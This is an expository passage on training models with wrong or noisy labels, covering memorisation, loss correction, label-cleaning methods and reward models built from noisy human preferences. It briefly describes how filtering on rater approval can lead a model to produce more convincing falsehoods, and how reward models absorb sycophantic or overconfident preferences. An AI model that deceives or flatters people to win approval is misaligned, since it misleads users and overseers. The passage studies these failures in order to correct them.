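Like every PAC guarantee, her expectation of a small loss in performance also assumes that future outputs come from the same source as the training examples. Suppose that on hard questions a model gives a correct answer 10% of the time, a falsehood that convinces every rater 2% of the time, and an obviously wrong answer otherwise. The raters misjudge only 2% of these answers. But if the developer keeps only the answers the raters approve, one in six of those is false. Training the model on the approved answers makes convincing falsehoods more common in its next batch, and if they are easier to produce than correct answers, their share can keep growing.

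## How neural networks absorb wrong labels, and how training can correct for them

The theorems on noisy labels describe a learner that searches a limited list of rules for the one that disagrees with the fewest labels. A short list is unlikely to contain a rule that fits random mistakes, so the mistakes show up as disagreements. A neural network computes its answers from adjustable numbers called weights, and a large network has enough of them to fit every label in its training data, right or wrong. A network that fits every label may have learned the intended rule, memorised the labels one by one, or done some of both.

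### Memorising random labels

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, replaced every label in CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 training pictures in ten classes, with a random one. A network with about 1.6 million weights memorised all the random labels, but it was right on only about 10% of new pictures, which is no better than guessing. When trained on the real labels, the same network again matched all of them, and it was right on 86% to 89% of new pictures.

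Random labels increased training time by only a small factor. On ImageNet, a much larger collection, a network matched 95% of a million random labels drawn from 1,000 classes. Zhang and colleagues also proved that a two-layer network with 2n + d weights can fit any labels on n examples, each described by d numbers. For 10,000 chatbot replies described by 100 numbers each, that is 20,100 weights, while even a small language model has over a hundred million.

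Angluin and Laird's method of estimating the noise rate therefore fails for such networks, because the lowest disagreement rate is zero however many labels are wrong. The pharmacy has to test the network on replies that it did not train on. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) explains that the ability to fit random labels also rules out a simple explanation from classical theory, that networks do well on new cases because they choose from a small class of possible rules.

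### Learning the rule despite heavy noise

A network that can memorise wrong labels may still learn the rule. Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, ran the kind of digit experiment that Simplicia cites in Davis's dialogue. They kept a fixed set of correctly labelled handwritten digits and added up to 100 randomly labelled examples for each one. With 100 added, about 89% of the labels are wrong, and a digit's correct label is only slightly more common than any other. The best network still recognised 91% of new digits. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was 85% with ten random labels for each correct one.

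Most of the added examples were repeats of the same pictures with different labels, so a network that gives one answer per picture could not have memorised them all. Rolnick and colleagues got essentially the same accuracy when they put the noisy labels on fresh pictures, so the repeats do not seem to explain the result.

The correct label has to remain the most frequent. Rolnick and colleagues made one wrong digit more common than the other wrong digits and found little effect until it was almost as common as the correct digit. Priebe, Huang and colleagues (2022) proved a matching limit for errors spread evenly over K classes in *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise*. With unlimited data, certain kinds of network reach the best possible accuracy if the share of wrong labels is below (K − 1)/K. That limit is 90% for ten digits but only 50% for a choice between "breaks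 the policy" and "fine".

A network also needs more correct labels when the noise is heavier. To reach 90% accuracy on the digits, Rolnick's network needed about 2,000 correct labels when each came with ten random ones, and about 10,000 when each came with fifty. The full training set grew from about 22,000 labels to about 510,000. In all these experiments, the chance of a particular wrong label could depend on the correct digit but not on the individual picture.

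### Why shared patterns usually come first

In *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) found that networks learn simple patterns shared by many examples before they memorise individual ones. They trained a network 100 times, each time from a different starting point and for a single pass through the data. With real pictures, the network consistently got some examples right and others wrong, which suggests that the easy examples fit a common pattern. When they replaced the pictures with random noise, all the examples were about equally hard.

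A small calculation shows why to expect this order. Suppose 100 training replies give a dose in milligrams, and random label flips have left 85 marked as violations and 15 marked "fine". Training reduces the *loss*, which measures how far the network's answers are from the labels. With the usual loss for yes-or-no questions, each example pushes the network's answer towards its label with a force equal to the gap between the label (1 or 0) and the predicted probability.

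At the start, the network gives every reply a probability of 50%, so all 100 labels push equally hard, and 85 of them push the right way. The probability for milligram doses rises until it reaches 85%, where the 85 correct labels, each pushing with a strength of 0.15, balance the 15 wrong ones, each pushing with a strength of 0.85. The shared feature can't reduce the loss any further, but each wrong label now pushes nearly six times as hard as each correct one. The network can fit a wrong label only by memorising details of that one reply, such as an unusual greeting, and from this point it learns mostly that way.

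*An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks* (2026) measured these two phases in a simple network trained with 20% to 80% of the labels corrupted. After five passes through the data, the network gave the correct answer on 96% of the corrupted examples when 20% of labels were corrupted, and on 83% when 80% were. Accuracy on new cases peaked between the third and sixth passes. Memorisation began around the tenth to twelfth pass, and after 200 passes the network had memorised at least 96% of the wrong labels.

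*Early stopping* uses the gap. The developer checks the network on held-out examples after each pass and keeps the version that did best. If errors are random flips, this works even when the held-out labels are as noisy as the training labels, because the disagreement rate still ranks the versions correctly on average. But if the same employee who searched only for milligrams labelled both sets, the version that best copies this error will get the highest held-out score.

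### Language models trained on wrong answers

In *Reason to Rote*, Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) found that small language models also learned the general pattern before they memorised the wrong labels. They trained a four-layer model on 40,000 additions of four-digit numbers and replaced 5% of the answers with wrong ones. By step 4,000, the model gave the correct first digit for nearly all the corrupted sums, although it had never seen their correct answers. It began to memorise the wrong answers after step 5,000, and by the end of training it reproduced nearly all of them while still adding new numbers correctly.

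The correct answers remained in the model's internal calculations. On the corrupted sums, Du and colleagues found that the third of the four layers favoured the correct digit about half the time and the memorised one about a tenth of the time. The memorised digit became the favoured answer only in the last layer. In a second task, which required combining two facts about fictional people, removing the intermediate fact from the model's calculations also made it worse at recalling the wrong answers it had memorised, because that recall relied on the general method.

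*Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) tested much heavier noise on pretrained models. *Fine-tuning* trains such a model further on a smaller, specialised dataset, here customer reviews labelled positive or negative. The table shows accuracy after flipping some of the labels.

| Model | Correct labels | 20% flipped | 30% flipped | 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 91% | 91% | 89% | 76% |
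| Qwen2-0.5B | 94% | 91% | 82% | 58% |
| Llama-2-7B | 94% | 92% | 95% | 85% |

Llama-2 did better with 30% of labels flipped than with none, so some of the differences are probably chance. The fall in accuracy at 40% is too large to be chance, even though most labels were still right and a learner with enough data could have found the rule. Spelling mistakes in the text of the reviews changed accuracy by less than half a point. All three models are small and old by current standards, and the largest lost the least accuracy.

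These flips were random. The same paper describes earlier work in which BERT, an older language model, handled artificial label noise well but did much worse with realistic errors that depended on the text.

### When wrong labels come first

The calculation with 85 right labels and 15 wrong ones assumes that most examples with a shared feature have the right label. If most have the wrong label, the network learns the error as early as any other pattern. Bai, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Subclass-Dominant Label Noise*, showed this by relabelling every picture of a landed aircraft in CIFAR-10 as a car. Only 2.7% of all labels were wrong, but the network learned them early in training, so early stopping could not separate them from the correct ones. The pharmacy's labels contain the same kind of error, because every dose written in words was marked "fine".

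Milder patterns in wrong labels can also reduce accuracy. In *Enhancing Sample Selection Against Label Noise by Cutting Mislabeled Easy Examples*, Yuan, Feng and colleagues (2025) gave 20,000 CIFAR-10 pictures wrong labels that depended on the picture, and sorted them by how early a network learned those labels. They split the mislabelled pictures into five groups of 4,000 and added each group separately to the same 30,000 correctly labelled pictures. All five training sets had about 12% wrong labels, but the group that the first network had learned earliest reduced accuracy the most. Many pictures in that group looked like their wrong class, such as an aeroplane against the sea labelled "ship".

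People often mislabel similar examples in the same way, which gives a network a pattern to learn. *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* (2021) compared real annotators' errors with artificial ones at the same noise level and found that networks fitted the human errors more easily. *Robust Testing for Deep Learning using Human Label Noise* (2024) describes a tight cluster of deer pictures that people had often labelled as horses. A network could reproduce such labels without memorising each picture, but one of the paper's measures suggested that artificial errors needed less memorisation overall.

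Under random noise, networks can even learn wrong labels before correct ones. Liu and Lu (2026), in *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, trained two-layer networks to add numbers and give the remainder after division by 113, using the whole dataset at each training step. The networks fitted the wrong labels slightly before the correct ones, as did a three-layer network trained on handwritten digits. Liu and Lu attribute this to each wrongly labelled example producing a stronger training signal. A low loss early in training therefore does not always indicate a correct label.

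Liu and Lu also found that a network can contain the right rule while giving poor answers. When 80% of the labels were wrong, they kept only the strongest repeating pattern in each neuron's weights, and the network then answered new sums almost perfectly. This worked because mathematicians already know what a solution to this kind of addition looks like inside a network. A method that didn't use that knowledge recovered less of the rule.

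### Correcting the loss

A developer who knows how often each kind of label is wrong can change the loss so that the errors cancel on average. Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues (2013), in *Learning with Noisy Labels*, worked this out for class-conditional noise. Write ℓ(t, y) for the ordinary loss when the prediction is t and the label is y, which is + for a violation and − for an acceptable reply. Let ρ₊ be the share of violations that the employee marks "fine", and ρ₋ the share of acceptable replies that the employee marks as violations. The corrected loss is

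ℓ̃(t, y) = [(1 − ρ₋ᵧ)ℓ(t, y) − ρᵧℓ(t, −y)] / (1 − ρ₊ − ρ₋).

The formula is the solution to two equations. A violation gets the right mark with probability 1 − ρ₊ and the wrong one with probability ρ₊, and the average corrected loss has to equal the loss on the correct label:

(1 − ρ₊)ℓ̃(t, +) + ρ₊ℓ̃(t, −) = ℓ(t, +).

Acceptable replies give the matching equation with ρ₋. The method works only if ρ₊ + ρ₋ is less than one.

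The employee who misses 60% of violations and wrongly flags 10% of acceptable replies has ρ₊ = 0.6 and ρ₋ = 0.1, so the divisor is 0.3. In this example, the ordinary loss is 0 when the prediction matches the label and 1 when it doesn't. If the network flags a reply that the employee marked as a violation, the corrected loss is (0.9 × 0 − 0.6 × 1)/0.3 = −2. The other entries are calculated the same way.

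| Prediction | Loss if marked as a violation | Loss if marked "fine" | Average for a real violation | Average for an acceptable reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag | −2 | 1.33 | 0 | 1 |
| Pass | 3 | −0.33 | 1 | 0 |

A real violation is labelled correctly 40% of the time, so flagging it has an average loss of 0.4 × (−2) + 0.6 × 1.33 = 0. Passing it has an average loss of 0.4 × 3 − 0.6 × 0.33 = 1. The average loss is therefore 0 for correct predictions and 1 for wrong ones, as it would be with perfect labels.

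In the earlier example of 1,000 replies, the intended rule contradicted 300 labels, and the rule "flag nothing" contradicted only 220. After correction, the losses add up to 0 for the intended rule and 400 for "flag nothing", which are the numbers of real errors they make.

Natarajan and colleagues also give a simpler correction, which weights the two kinds of mark differently. For this employee, contradicting a "breaks the policy" mark should count three times as much as contradicting a "fine" mark. The intended rule then has a total loss of 60 × 3 + 240 = 420, which is still lower than the total for flagging nothing, 220 × 3 = 660. This correction produces no negative losses.

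#### Variance and memorisation

The corrected loss is right only on average. For any one reply, the employee's choice of mark changes the loss by 1/(1 − ρ₊ − ρ₋), or 3.3 points here. The intended rule's measured error on 1,000 replies has a standard error of about 4 percentage points. If the employee also wrongly flagged 30% of acceptable replies, the divisor would fall to 0.1 and the standard error would rise to about 15 points. Restoring the original precision would take about 13 times as many labels. When both rates equal η, the divisor is 1 − 2η, the same quantity that determines how many examples a learner needs under random flips.

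This problem is worst with small datasets. On a heart disease dataset with 270 patients, the corrected loss gave 83% accuracy with 20% of the labels flipped but only 57% with 40% flipped.

*Learning in the Presence of Corruption* (2015) points out that the corrected loss can be negative even when the ordinary loss never is. Because the usual loss for networks has no upper limit, a large network can keep pushing the corrected loss down indefinitely by memorising the marks and becoming ever more confident in them. The error bound that Natarajan and colleagues proved does not rule this out. It depends on how well the class of rules can fit random labels, and Zhang's networks fit them almost perfectly, which makes the bound too loose to be useful. A developer using the corrected loss would still need early stopping or some other limit on memorisation.

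#### Wrong noise rates

*Peer Loss Functions* (2019) calls the need to know the error rates the bottleneck of such methods, and proposes an alternative that doesn't require them. The harm from a wrong estimate of the rates depends on where it puts the cutoff. The corrected loss favours flagging a reply when the chance that the employee marks it is above (1 − ρ₊ + ρ₋)/2, which is 25% for the true rates. As before, any cutoff between 10% and 40% gives the intended rule.

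If the company knows the false alarm rate, any estimate of the miss rate between 30% and 90% is therefore safe. If it believes the employee misses only 20% of violations, the cutoff becomes 45% and the network learns to flag nothing. Consistent with this wide safe range, Natarajan and colleagues found that accuracy usually changed little when they gave their algorithm the wrong rates. Borderline replies have less room for error, because their chance of being marked lies between 10% and 40%.

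Natarajan and colleagues chose the error rates by trying several values and keeping those that gave the best accuracy on held-out noisy labels. That was reasonable in their experiments, where both error rates were below one half. In the pharmacy example, held-out accuracy would favour rates that lead to flagging nothing, because flagging nothing contradicts the fewest labels.

Even a correction that uses the right error rates cannot fix errors confined to one kind of case. The employee who searched for milligrams missed only the doses written in words, but a correction based on that employee's average miss rate of 37.5% treats every violation as equally likely to be missed. The employee never marked replies with a dose in words as violations, so their scores stay below any cutoff.

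### Finding suspicious labels

A developer can also try to find the wrong labels and remove or correct them, instead of changing the loss. The simplest method is to train a network for a few passes, rank the examples by loss, and keep those with the lowest loss. This relies on the network having learned the shared patterns but not yet the individual errors. *Enhanced Sample Selection with Confidence Tracking* (2025) warns that stopping too early or too late harms the selection. The developer also has to decide how many examples to keep, and will discard good labels if it overestimates the noise rate or keep bad ones if it underestimates it.

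Low-loss selection and related methods can work very well on random errors. *LiLAW* (2025) includes a comparison on a set of pictures with half the labels wrong at random. After three training passes, one established score ranked a wrong label as more suspicious than a right one 97% of the time.

A more careful test, from *Confident Learning* (Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang, 2019), starts by training models on parts of the data, so that each example gets its predicted probabilities from a model that wasn't trained on its label. It then sets each class's threshold at the average predicted probability of that class among the examples labelled with it. An example labelled "fine" counts as a likely violation if its predicted probability of being a violation reaches the violation threshold. If an example reaches several thresholds, the test picks the class with the highest probability.

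Suppose the models have learned exactly how often the pharmacy's employee marks each kind of reply, so they give real violations a 40% probability of being marked as violations and acceptable replies 10%. The 220 replies marked as violations include 160 real ones and 60 false alarms, so the threshold for violations is (160 × 0.4 + 60 × 0.1)/220, or about 32%. Similarly, the threshold for "fine" is about 81%. The 240 missed violations have a 40% probability of "violation" and the 60 false alarms have a 90% probability of "fine", both above the thresholds. The procedure therefore finds all 300 wrong labels, and counting them gives the two error rates required for loss correction. A test that flagged only labels with a predicted probability below one half would not have flagged the 240 missed violations.

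Confident learning assumes class-conditional noise and accurate predicted probabilities. If every reply that gives a dose in words is marked "fine", the models assign those replies almost no chance of being violations, and the method flags none of those labels as wrong. It also rejects correct labels on rare cases. The reply about paracetamol to a customer who had swallowed a whole packet is correctly marked as a violation, but it looks like dozens of acceptable explanations. The models would probably give it a high probability of "fine", and the method would discard the most important label in the set.

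Every method that looks for surprising labels can mistake difficult examples for mislabelled ones. In an example from *On Revisiting Entropy for Identifying Mislabeled Images* (2026), a network was about as uncertain about a photograph of a difficult but correctly labelled mole as about one of a mole mislabelled as melanoma. *Detecting labeling bias using influence functions* (2026) identified the ten training examples that contributed most to a network's mistake on a given test picture. For a handwritten digit, all ten had flipped labels. For a chest X-ray, only three did, and chance alone would have produced about two, since 20% of the training labels were flipped. Others among the ten were scans with odd patterns or artefacts. In preference data, too, *Principled Data Selection for Alignment* (2025) found that flipping the labels on the hardest 40% of examples did not help, which suggests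 that most were not mislabelled.

Some newer methods look for wrong labels that a network learns early. Yuan and colleagues select the examples that the network learned quickly and check them against a later version of the same network. They remove an example if the later version confidently disagrees with its label and small changes to the picture hardly affect the loss. Bai and colleagues group the examples of each class by how the network represents them late in training, treat the largest group as correct, and relabel each remaining group to match the nearest class. Their method would find the replies that give doses in words only if the network represented them separately from the acceptable replies.

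Relabelling a flagged example is safer than deleting it, provided the second labeller makes different mistakes. *Hide and Seek in Noise Labels* (2025) uses a language model to relabel examples instead of human experts, which saves money. But if the model missed doses written in words, as the employee did, it would confirm the employee's wrong labels.

### Using a small trusted set

The company can estimate the noise rates from trusted labels. Suppose a pharmacist carefully relabels 100 random replies and finds that the employee missed 24 of 40 violations and wrongly flagged 6 of 60 acceptable replies. These counts give the correct rates, 60% and 10%, but with so few labels the divisor 1 − ρ₊ − ρ₋ could plausibly be anywhere from 0.13 to 0.47. That range is too wide to measure a rule's true error precisely, but the company can still choose a rule, because the cutoff would be between about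 17% and 33%, well inside the safe range. With 1,000 trusted labels, the divisor's range narrows to about 0.25 to 0.35.

Random checks require a lot of reading when violations are rare. If only 1% of replies break the policy, the pharmacist would have to read about 4,000 to find 40 violations. Checking only the replies that the employee marked would be quicker, but the pharmacist would not see any violations that the employee missed.

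A developer can also use trusted labels to reweight the noisy examples. An example's weight is the share of similar cases that should have its label, divided by the share that actually have it. All clear violations should be marked, but the employee marks only 40% of them, so each marked one gets a weight of 1/0.4 = 2.5. Violations marked "fine" get a weight of zero. The 160 marked violations then count as 400, the true number. Small denominators are a problem here too. If the employee marked only 2% of some kind of violation, each marked example would count fifty times, and a few such examples could dominate a neural network's training. *Classification with Noisy Labels by Importance Reweighting* (2014) leaves accurate estimation of the probabilities used in such weights to future work.

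Reweighting cannot help with the replies with doses written in words, because none of them is labelled correctly and so there is no correct example to give more weight to. The company has to correct the labels or add the pharmacist's own examples to the training data.

Bai and colleagues found encouraging evidence for this approach when they trained networks on pictures in 20 broad classes with 20% of the labels wrong. In one case the errors were systematic, with pictures from one subclass of each class mislabelled, such as whales as fish. Accuracy was 68.5% with these errors, 72.3% with random errors and 85.2% with correct labels. They then retrained only the last layer of each network on correct labels, which raised accuracy to 81.7% for the systematic errors but only to 73.4% for the random ones. The network trained to label whales as fish still represented them differently in its earlier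 layers, so correcting the last layer repaired most of the damage. They designed this test to measure what the earlier layers had learned, and it does not establish how few trusted labels would be enough.

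## Reward models trained on noisy human preferences

To collect labels for a reward model, developers often show a rater two answers to the same question and ask which is better. Comparing two answers is easier than scoring one, but it introduces randomness that the theory of flipped labels doesn't cover. When the answers are about equally good, two careful raters can choose differently without either making a mistake.

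### The Bradley–Terry model

Most reward models handle this randomness with a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Each answer has a reward r, and the chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their rewards:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B))).

When two responses have equal rewards, the model gives each a 50% chance of being preferred by a rater. A gap of 1 gives the response with the higher reward a 73% chance, a gap of 2 gives it 88% and a gap of 4 gives it 98%. Training adjusts the rewards to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible.

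Suppose 62% of raters prefer the shorter of two explanations of what ibuprofen is for, and 38% prefer the longer one. A reward gap of 0.5 between the explanations fits both groups, so the minority's labels are not errors. They are useful because the split shows how large the gap is. If every rater always chose the better answer, the labels would show only which answer is better, and training could push the two rewards apart without limit.

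If raters press the wrong button 10% of the time, regardless of which answers they compare, the chance that a label favours A becomes 0.1 + 0.8P, where P is the chance without these errors. This never rises above 90%. For a gap of 4, labels favour the better answer 89% of the time instead of 98%, and a reward model that ignores flipped labels would estimate the gap as about 2. The better answer still scores higher, but the model penalises a serious fault no more than it should penalise a moderate one.

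The shrunken gaps are also inconsistent with each other. If A beats B by 2 and B beats C by 2, flips reduce each of those gaps to about 1.4, but the gap between A and C from 4 to about 2. No set of rewards fits all three comparisons, so the trained rewards are a compromise.

A developer can tell flipped labels from close calls by having several raters compare some pairs with an obvious winner. The Bradley–Terry model predicts almost no disagreement on these pairs, so any disagreement probably comes from flipped labels. This test doesn't reveal shortcuts that the raters share. If they all like long answers, for example, their labels will fit the Bradley–Terry model very well, but the fitted reward will include length.

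### How noisy preference data are

*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) estimates the share of wrong labels in five public datasets.

| Dataset | What the original labels record | Estimated noise |
|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Severity of harm, judged by people and AI | 1.4% |
| HelpSteer | Helpfulness, rated by people | 3.6% |
| UltraFeedback | Overall quality, rated by GPT-4 | 6.1% |
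| HH-RLHF | Which of two answers a person preferred | 39.0% |
| SHP | Which of two Reddit comments readers preferred | 47.8% |

The estimates are the shares of labels that Cleanlab, software based on the confident learning test of Northcutt and colleagues, flagged. Nobody checked the flagged labels by hand. Pan and colleagues work with reward models that judge one answer at a time, which suits the first three datasets because their labels are ratings of single answers. HH-RLHF and SHP contain comparisons instead. Pan and colleagues count 321,600 samples in HH-RLHF, exactly twice its 160,800 training comparisons, which suggests that they turned each comparison into a winner marked "good" and a loser marked "bad".

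This conversion can make correct labels look noisy. A good answer that lost to a slightly better one is now labelled "bad", although the rater chose correctly. Suppose every comparison is right, but a classifier given only one answer can't predict well whether it won, so its estimates of the chance of winning are spread evenly between 37% and 63%. Confident learning would then flag about 39% of the labels as likely errors. If the estimates ranged only from 47% to 53%, it would flag about 48%. The two high figures may therefore be mainly due to the difficulty of telling from a single answer whether it beat its rival.

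A human check of HH-RLHF found far fewer errors. *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (Min, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports a manual review of 100 random comparisons from the helpfulness half of the dataset. Reviewers judged 13 labels wrong, 69 right, and 18 tied. With a sample of 100, the error rate could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 7% to 21%, which is still well below 39%.

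Disagreement about values can inflate the estimates further. *CleanRM* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which one answer offers concrete help and another offers empathy and reassurance. The paper treats the practical answer as the true preference, so a label from a rater who values comfort more counts as noise. If 40% of raters valued comfort more, the noise rate on such pairs would be 40% even if no rater made a mistake. "Correcting" these labels would replace the minority's values with the majority's rather than fix errors, though that may be a reasonable policy.

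### How much noise lowers accuracy

Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, measured the effect of noise by adding it deliberately. Their raters had compared answers on a seven-point scale, from "significantly worse" through a tie to "significantly better". They replaced a share of these labels with random points on the scale and trained a reward model with eight billion weights on the result. They tested it on RewardBench and RM-Bench, which check how often a reward model scores the better of two answers higher.

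A random point on the scale has the right direction three times in seven, so far fewer labels end up reversed than randomised.

| Labels randomised | Preferences reversed | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0.843 | 0.654 |
| 25% | 11% | 0.804 | 0.655 |
| 50% | 21% | 0.757 | 0.629 |
| 75% | 32% | 0.722 | 0.597 |
| 100% | 43% | 0.532 | 0.452 |

Even when 75% of the labels are randomised, 57% of the preferences are still correct, so a reward model can still learn from them. When all the labels are randomised, correct and incorrect preferences are equally common, and the model's accuracy is close to chance.

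The first drop on RewardBench may be partly due to chance. In another experiment, Afsharrad and colleagues moved labels up or down by one point, which can turn a slight preference into a tie but can't reverse it. Scores ranged from 0.808 to 0.846, and the highest came from moving every label.

Noise on close calls seems easier to tolerate. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, used a large reward model in place of human raters, so they knew the "true" reward of every answer. They trained small reward models on up to 300,000 comparisons, used them to pick the best of many answers, and recorded the highest true reward this achieved. The gain grew very slowly, in line with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. Increasing M from 600 to 300,000 raises √(log M) by about 1, and the same increase again would take about 1.2 billion comparisons.

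When Aouad and colleagues drew the labels at random from the Bradley–Terry formula, 33.6% of them differed from the noiseless labels, yet the trend persisted. For the smallest reward model, the curve explained 95% of the variation in the gain, compared with 99% for noiseless labels. But most of the changed labels would have been on pairs with similar rewards, where choosing the worse answer loses little reward. Flipping a third of the labels regardless of the difference in reward would be a harsher test. A good fit also shows only that the curve kept its shape, and noisy labels could still lower the whole curve.

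### Smoothing and correcting the loss

*Label smoothing* trains the reward model as if the losing answer had won with a small probability ε:

smoothed loss = (1 − ε) × loss for the label + ε × loss for the reversed label.

Label smoothing stops training from pushing rewards very far apart to fit a few labels. But it doesn't correct flipped labels, and on average it has the same effect as flipping more of them. If 10% of labels are flipped on a pair that every attentive rater would judge the same way, ordinary training settles on a reward gap of 2.2, and smoothing with ε = 0.1 reduces it to 1.5. Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026) tested smoothing in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* and found no consistent benefit. Accuracy changed by between −0.6 and +0.2 points on new comparisons from the training source, and by between −3.4 and +2.4 points on RewardBench.

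*Provably Robust DPO* (2024) subtracts the reversed loss instead of adding it. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. An answer's reward depends on how much more likely the trained model is to write it than the original model was. If raters flip every label with the same known probability ε, the corrected loss is

[(1 − ε) × loss for the label − ε × loss for the reversed label] / (1 − 2ε).

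*Provably Robust DPO* uses the loss correction of Natarajan and colleagues with equal error rates. On average, the corrected loss equals the loss on unflipped labels. The same formula works for an ordinary reward model. The paper reports that its method withstands flipped labels better than plain or smoothed DPO.

The correction depends heavily on ε. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) suggests that values between 5% and 20% cover most real annotation. If a developer took the 39% estimate for HH-RLHF at face value, training would turn a mild majority preference into near certainty, because the formula treats all the disagreement on close calls as flips. With ε = 0.39, the average corrected loss keeps falling as the gap widens whenever more than 61% of raters would choose the same answer.

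Flip rates may also depend on the order of the answers. Suppose raters favour whichever answer comes first, so they flip 20% of labels when the second answer is better and 5% when the first is. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025) shows that swapping answers together with their labels can make such rates equal. If the developer swaps a random half of the pairs, both rates become 12.5%. This works because the order is arbitrary, but it doesn't correct a preference for long answers, since swapping doesn't change which answer is longer.

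*When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) lets the flip rate vary from pair to pair and learns it during training. With the right flip rates, its loss has the same best solution as ordinary training on clean labels. The paper also proves that the estimated flip rates converge quickly, but the proof assumes that training starts from an accurate reward model, and a developer who already had one would have much less need for the method.

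### A few clean labels

CleanRM gets its information about errors from trusted labels instead. It applies to single answers marked 1 for good or 0 for bad, and it has two stages.

In the first stage, a small network uses each answer's text to predict μ, the chance that raters mark the answer bad if it is good, and ν, the chance that they mark it good if it is bad. The method then converts each mark r (1 for good, 0 for bad) into an estimate of the correct label, (r − ν)/(1 − μ − ν). With μ = 0.4 and ν = 0.1, a mark of 1 becomes 1.8 and a mark of 0 becomes −0.2. For a good answer, these estimates average to 1.

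The network learns its error rates by comparing these estimates with the clean labels. An *optimal transport* calculation matches the noisy answers with the clean ones so that the total difference in meaning and label is as small as possible. Training adjusts the error rates to reduce this total. If raters often marked good medical answers as bad, for example, the estimates would match the clean medical answers only after μ had risen for such answers.

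The second stage trains the reward model with the usual loss correction, but uses each answer's own error rates.

Pan and colleagues kept 5% of the training labels clean and corrupted the rest. The table shows R², the share of the variation in correct labels that each reward model predicted. A negative value means the model predicted the labels less accurately than if it had given every answer the average score.

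| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | −0.19 | 0.38 | 0.65 |
| Correction with one error rate for all answers | 0.10 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| Best competing method, also with clean labels | 0.29 | 0.47 | 0.77 |
| CleanRM | 0.34 | 0.48 | 0.80 |

The second row shows how much the improvement depends on letting the error rate vary. The improvement also carried over to a language model trained against the reward model. Its safety score on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, rose from 0.67 without correction to 0.79 with CleanRM.

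Pan and colleagues created these errors artificially by flipping labels with probabilities based on another reward model's predictions, so the error rates followed a pattern that a similar network could probably learn from the text. Real raters may be less predictable. The method also requires μ + ν to be below 1 for every answer. The pharmacy employee who passed every dose written in words breaks this condition, because ν is 1 for those replies.

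SelectiveRM, from the optimal transport paper, needs no clean labels. It discards a fixed share of the labels, those that differ most from the labels of similar answers. On the same HelpSteer test it reached an R² of 0.29. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that it may fail when errors follow a consistent pattern, because a wrong label then matches the labels of similar answers.

### Tracing errors to particular labels

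*Influence functions* estimate how a model would change if one training label counted slightly more. Min and colleagues use them to find labels that make a reward model worse on a small set of trusted comparisons. The influence of label i is

influence = −g_trusted · H⁻¹ g_i,

where g_i is the gradient of the loss on that label, meaning the direction in which changing the weights increases the loss fastest. The gradient g_trusted is the same for the trusted comparisons, and H describes the curvature of the training loss. Giving label i more weight moves the model along −H⁻¹g_i. If that movement increases the loss on the trusted comparisons, the influence is positive and the label is suspect.

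H is far too large to compute for a language model, so Min and colleagues approximate it using the gradients of the individual labels. They also compress each gradient from 160 megabytes to 256 kilobytes, which makes it practical to store one for every label.

The method was tested on 15,000 comparisons from HH-RLHF in which some labels had been flipped. In one version, 6.6% of the labels were flipped to favour longer answers, and in another, 4.2% were flipped to favour sycophantic answers, which flatter the user or agree too readily. The method ranked a random biased label as more suspicious than a random unbiased one 80% of the time for length and 71% for sycophancy. Other scoring methods reached about 60%, and guessing would give 50%.

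This method can catch systematic errors, which a comparison with neighbouring labels can't, because the trusted set supplies outside information. As few as 50 trusted comparisons were enough, but they have to be chosen to expose a particular error. Min and colleagues found the bias towards length by using comparisons in which the better answer was short, so a developer must already suspect a bias to find it this way. The trusted comparisons also have to resemble the training data. When they came from another dataset, the figure fell from 80% to 62%.

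People judged 47 of the 100 most suspicious labels in the original HH-RLHF data wrong, 38 correct and 15 ties. They judged only 13 of 100 random labels wrong. Sending suspicious labels to a second rater therefore makes sense, but flipping them all automatically would introduce nearly as many errors as it removed.

Influence scores might also help train raters. Min and colleagues simulated an expert and a non-expert who weighted qualities such as correctness and brevity differently. They adjusted the non-expert's weights according to which of its labels had helped or harmed accuracy on the expert's comparisons. Agreement between the two rose by about 16%. However, both raters were formulas that used the same quality scores for every answer, whereas a real non-expert might misjudge correctness itself.

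### Turning preferences into written principles

A reward model's rule is spread across billions of weights, which makes a wrong rule hard to spot. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024) instead summarises a set of comparisons as a short list of principles in plain language, called a constitution. A language model reads the comparisons and proposes principles that might explain them. The method groups similar proposals and keeps one from each group. It then tests the remaining principles against the data and keeps those that fit well. The aim is for a language model following the constitution to reproduce as many of the original choices as possible.

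Randomly flipped labels should do little harm if there are enough comparisons, because they don't change which principle matches the most labels on average. Systematic errors do produce wrong principles. If raters usually choose a confident falsehood over a hesitant truth, "prefer the more confident answer" can match more of their choices than "prefer the correct answer", and a method that maximises agreement will then select the wrong principle.

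The advantage is that a person can read this principle and remove it without knowing which labels were wrong, but only if the wording describes the habit plainly. A language model might instead describe it as "prefer the clear and authoritative answer", which sounds like something the company wants. Short constitutions may also omit rare but important exceptions. A principle about customers who have taken an overdose would affect so few comparisons that it would hardly change the overall agreement.

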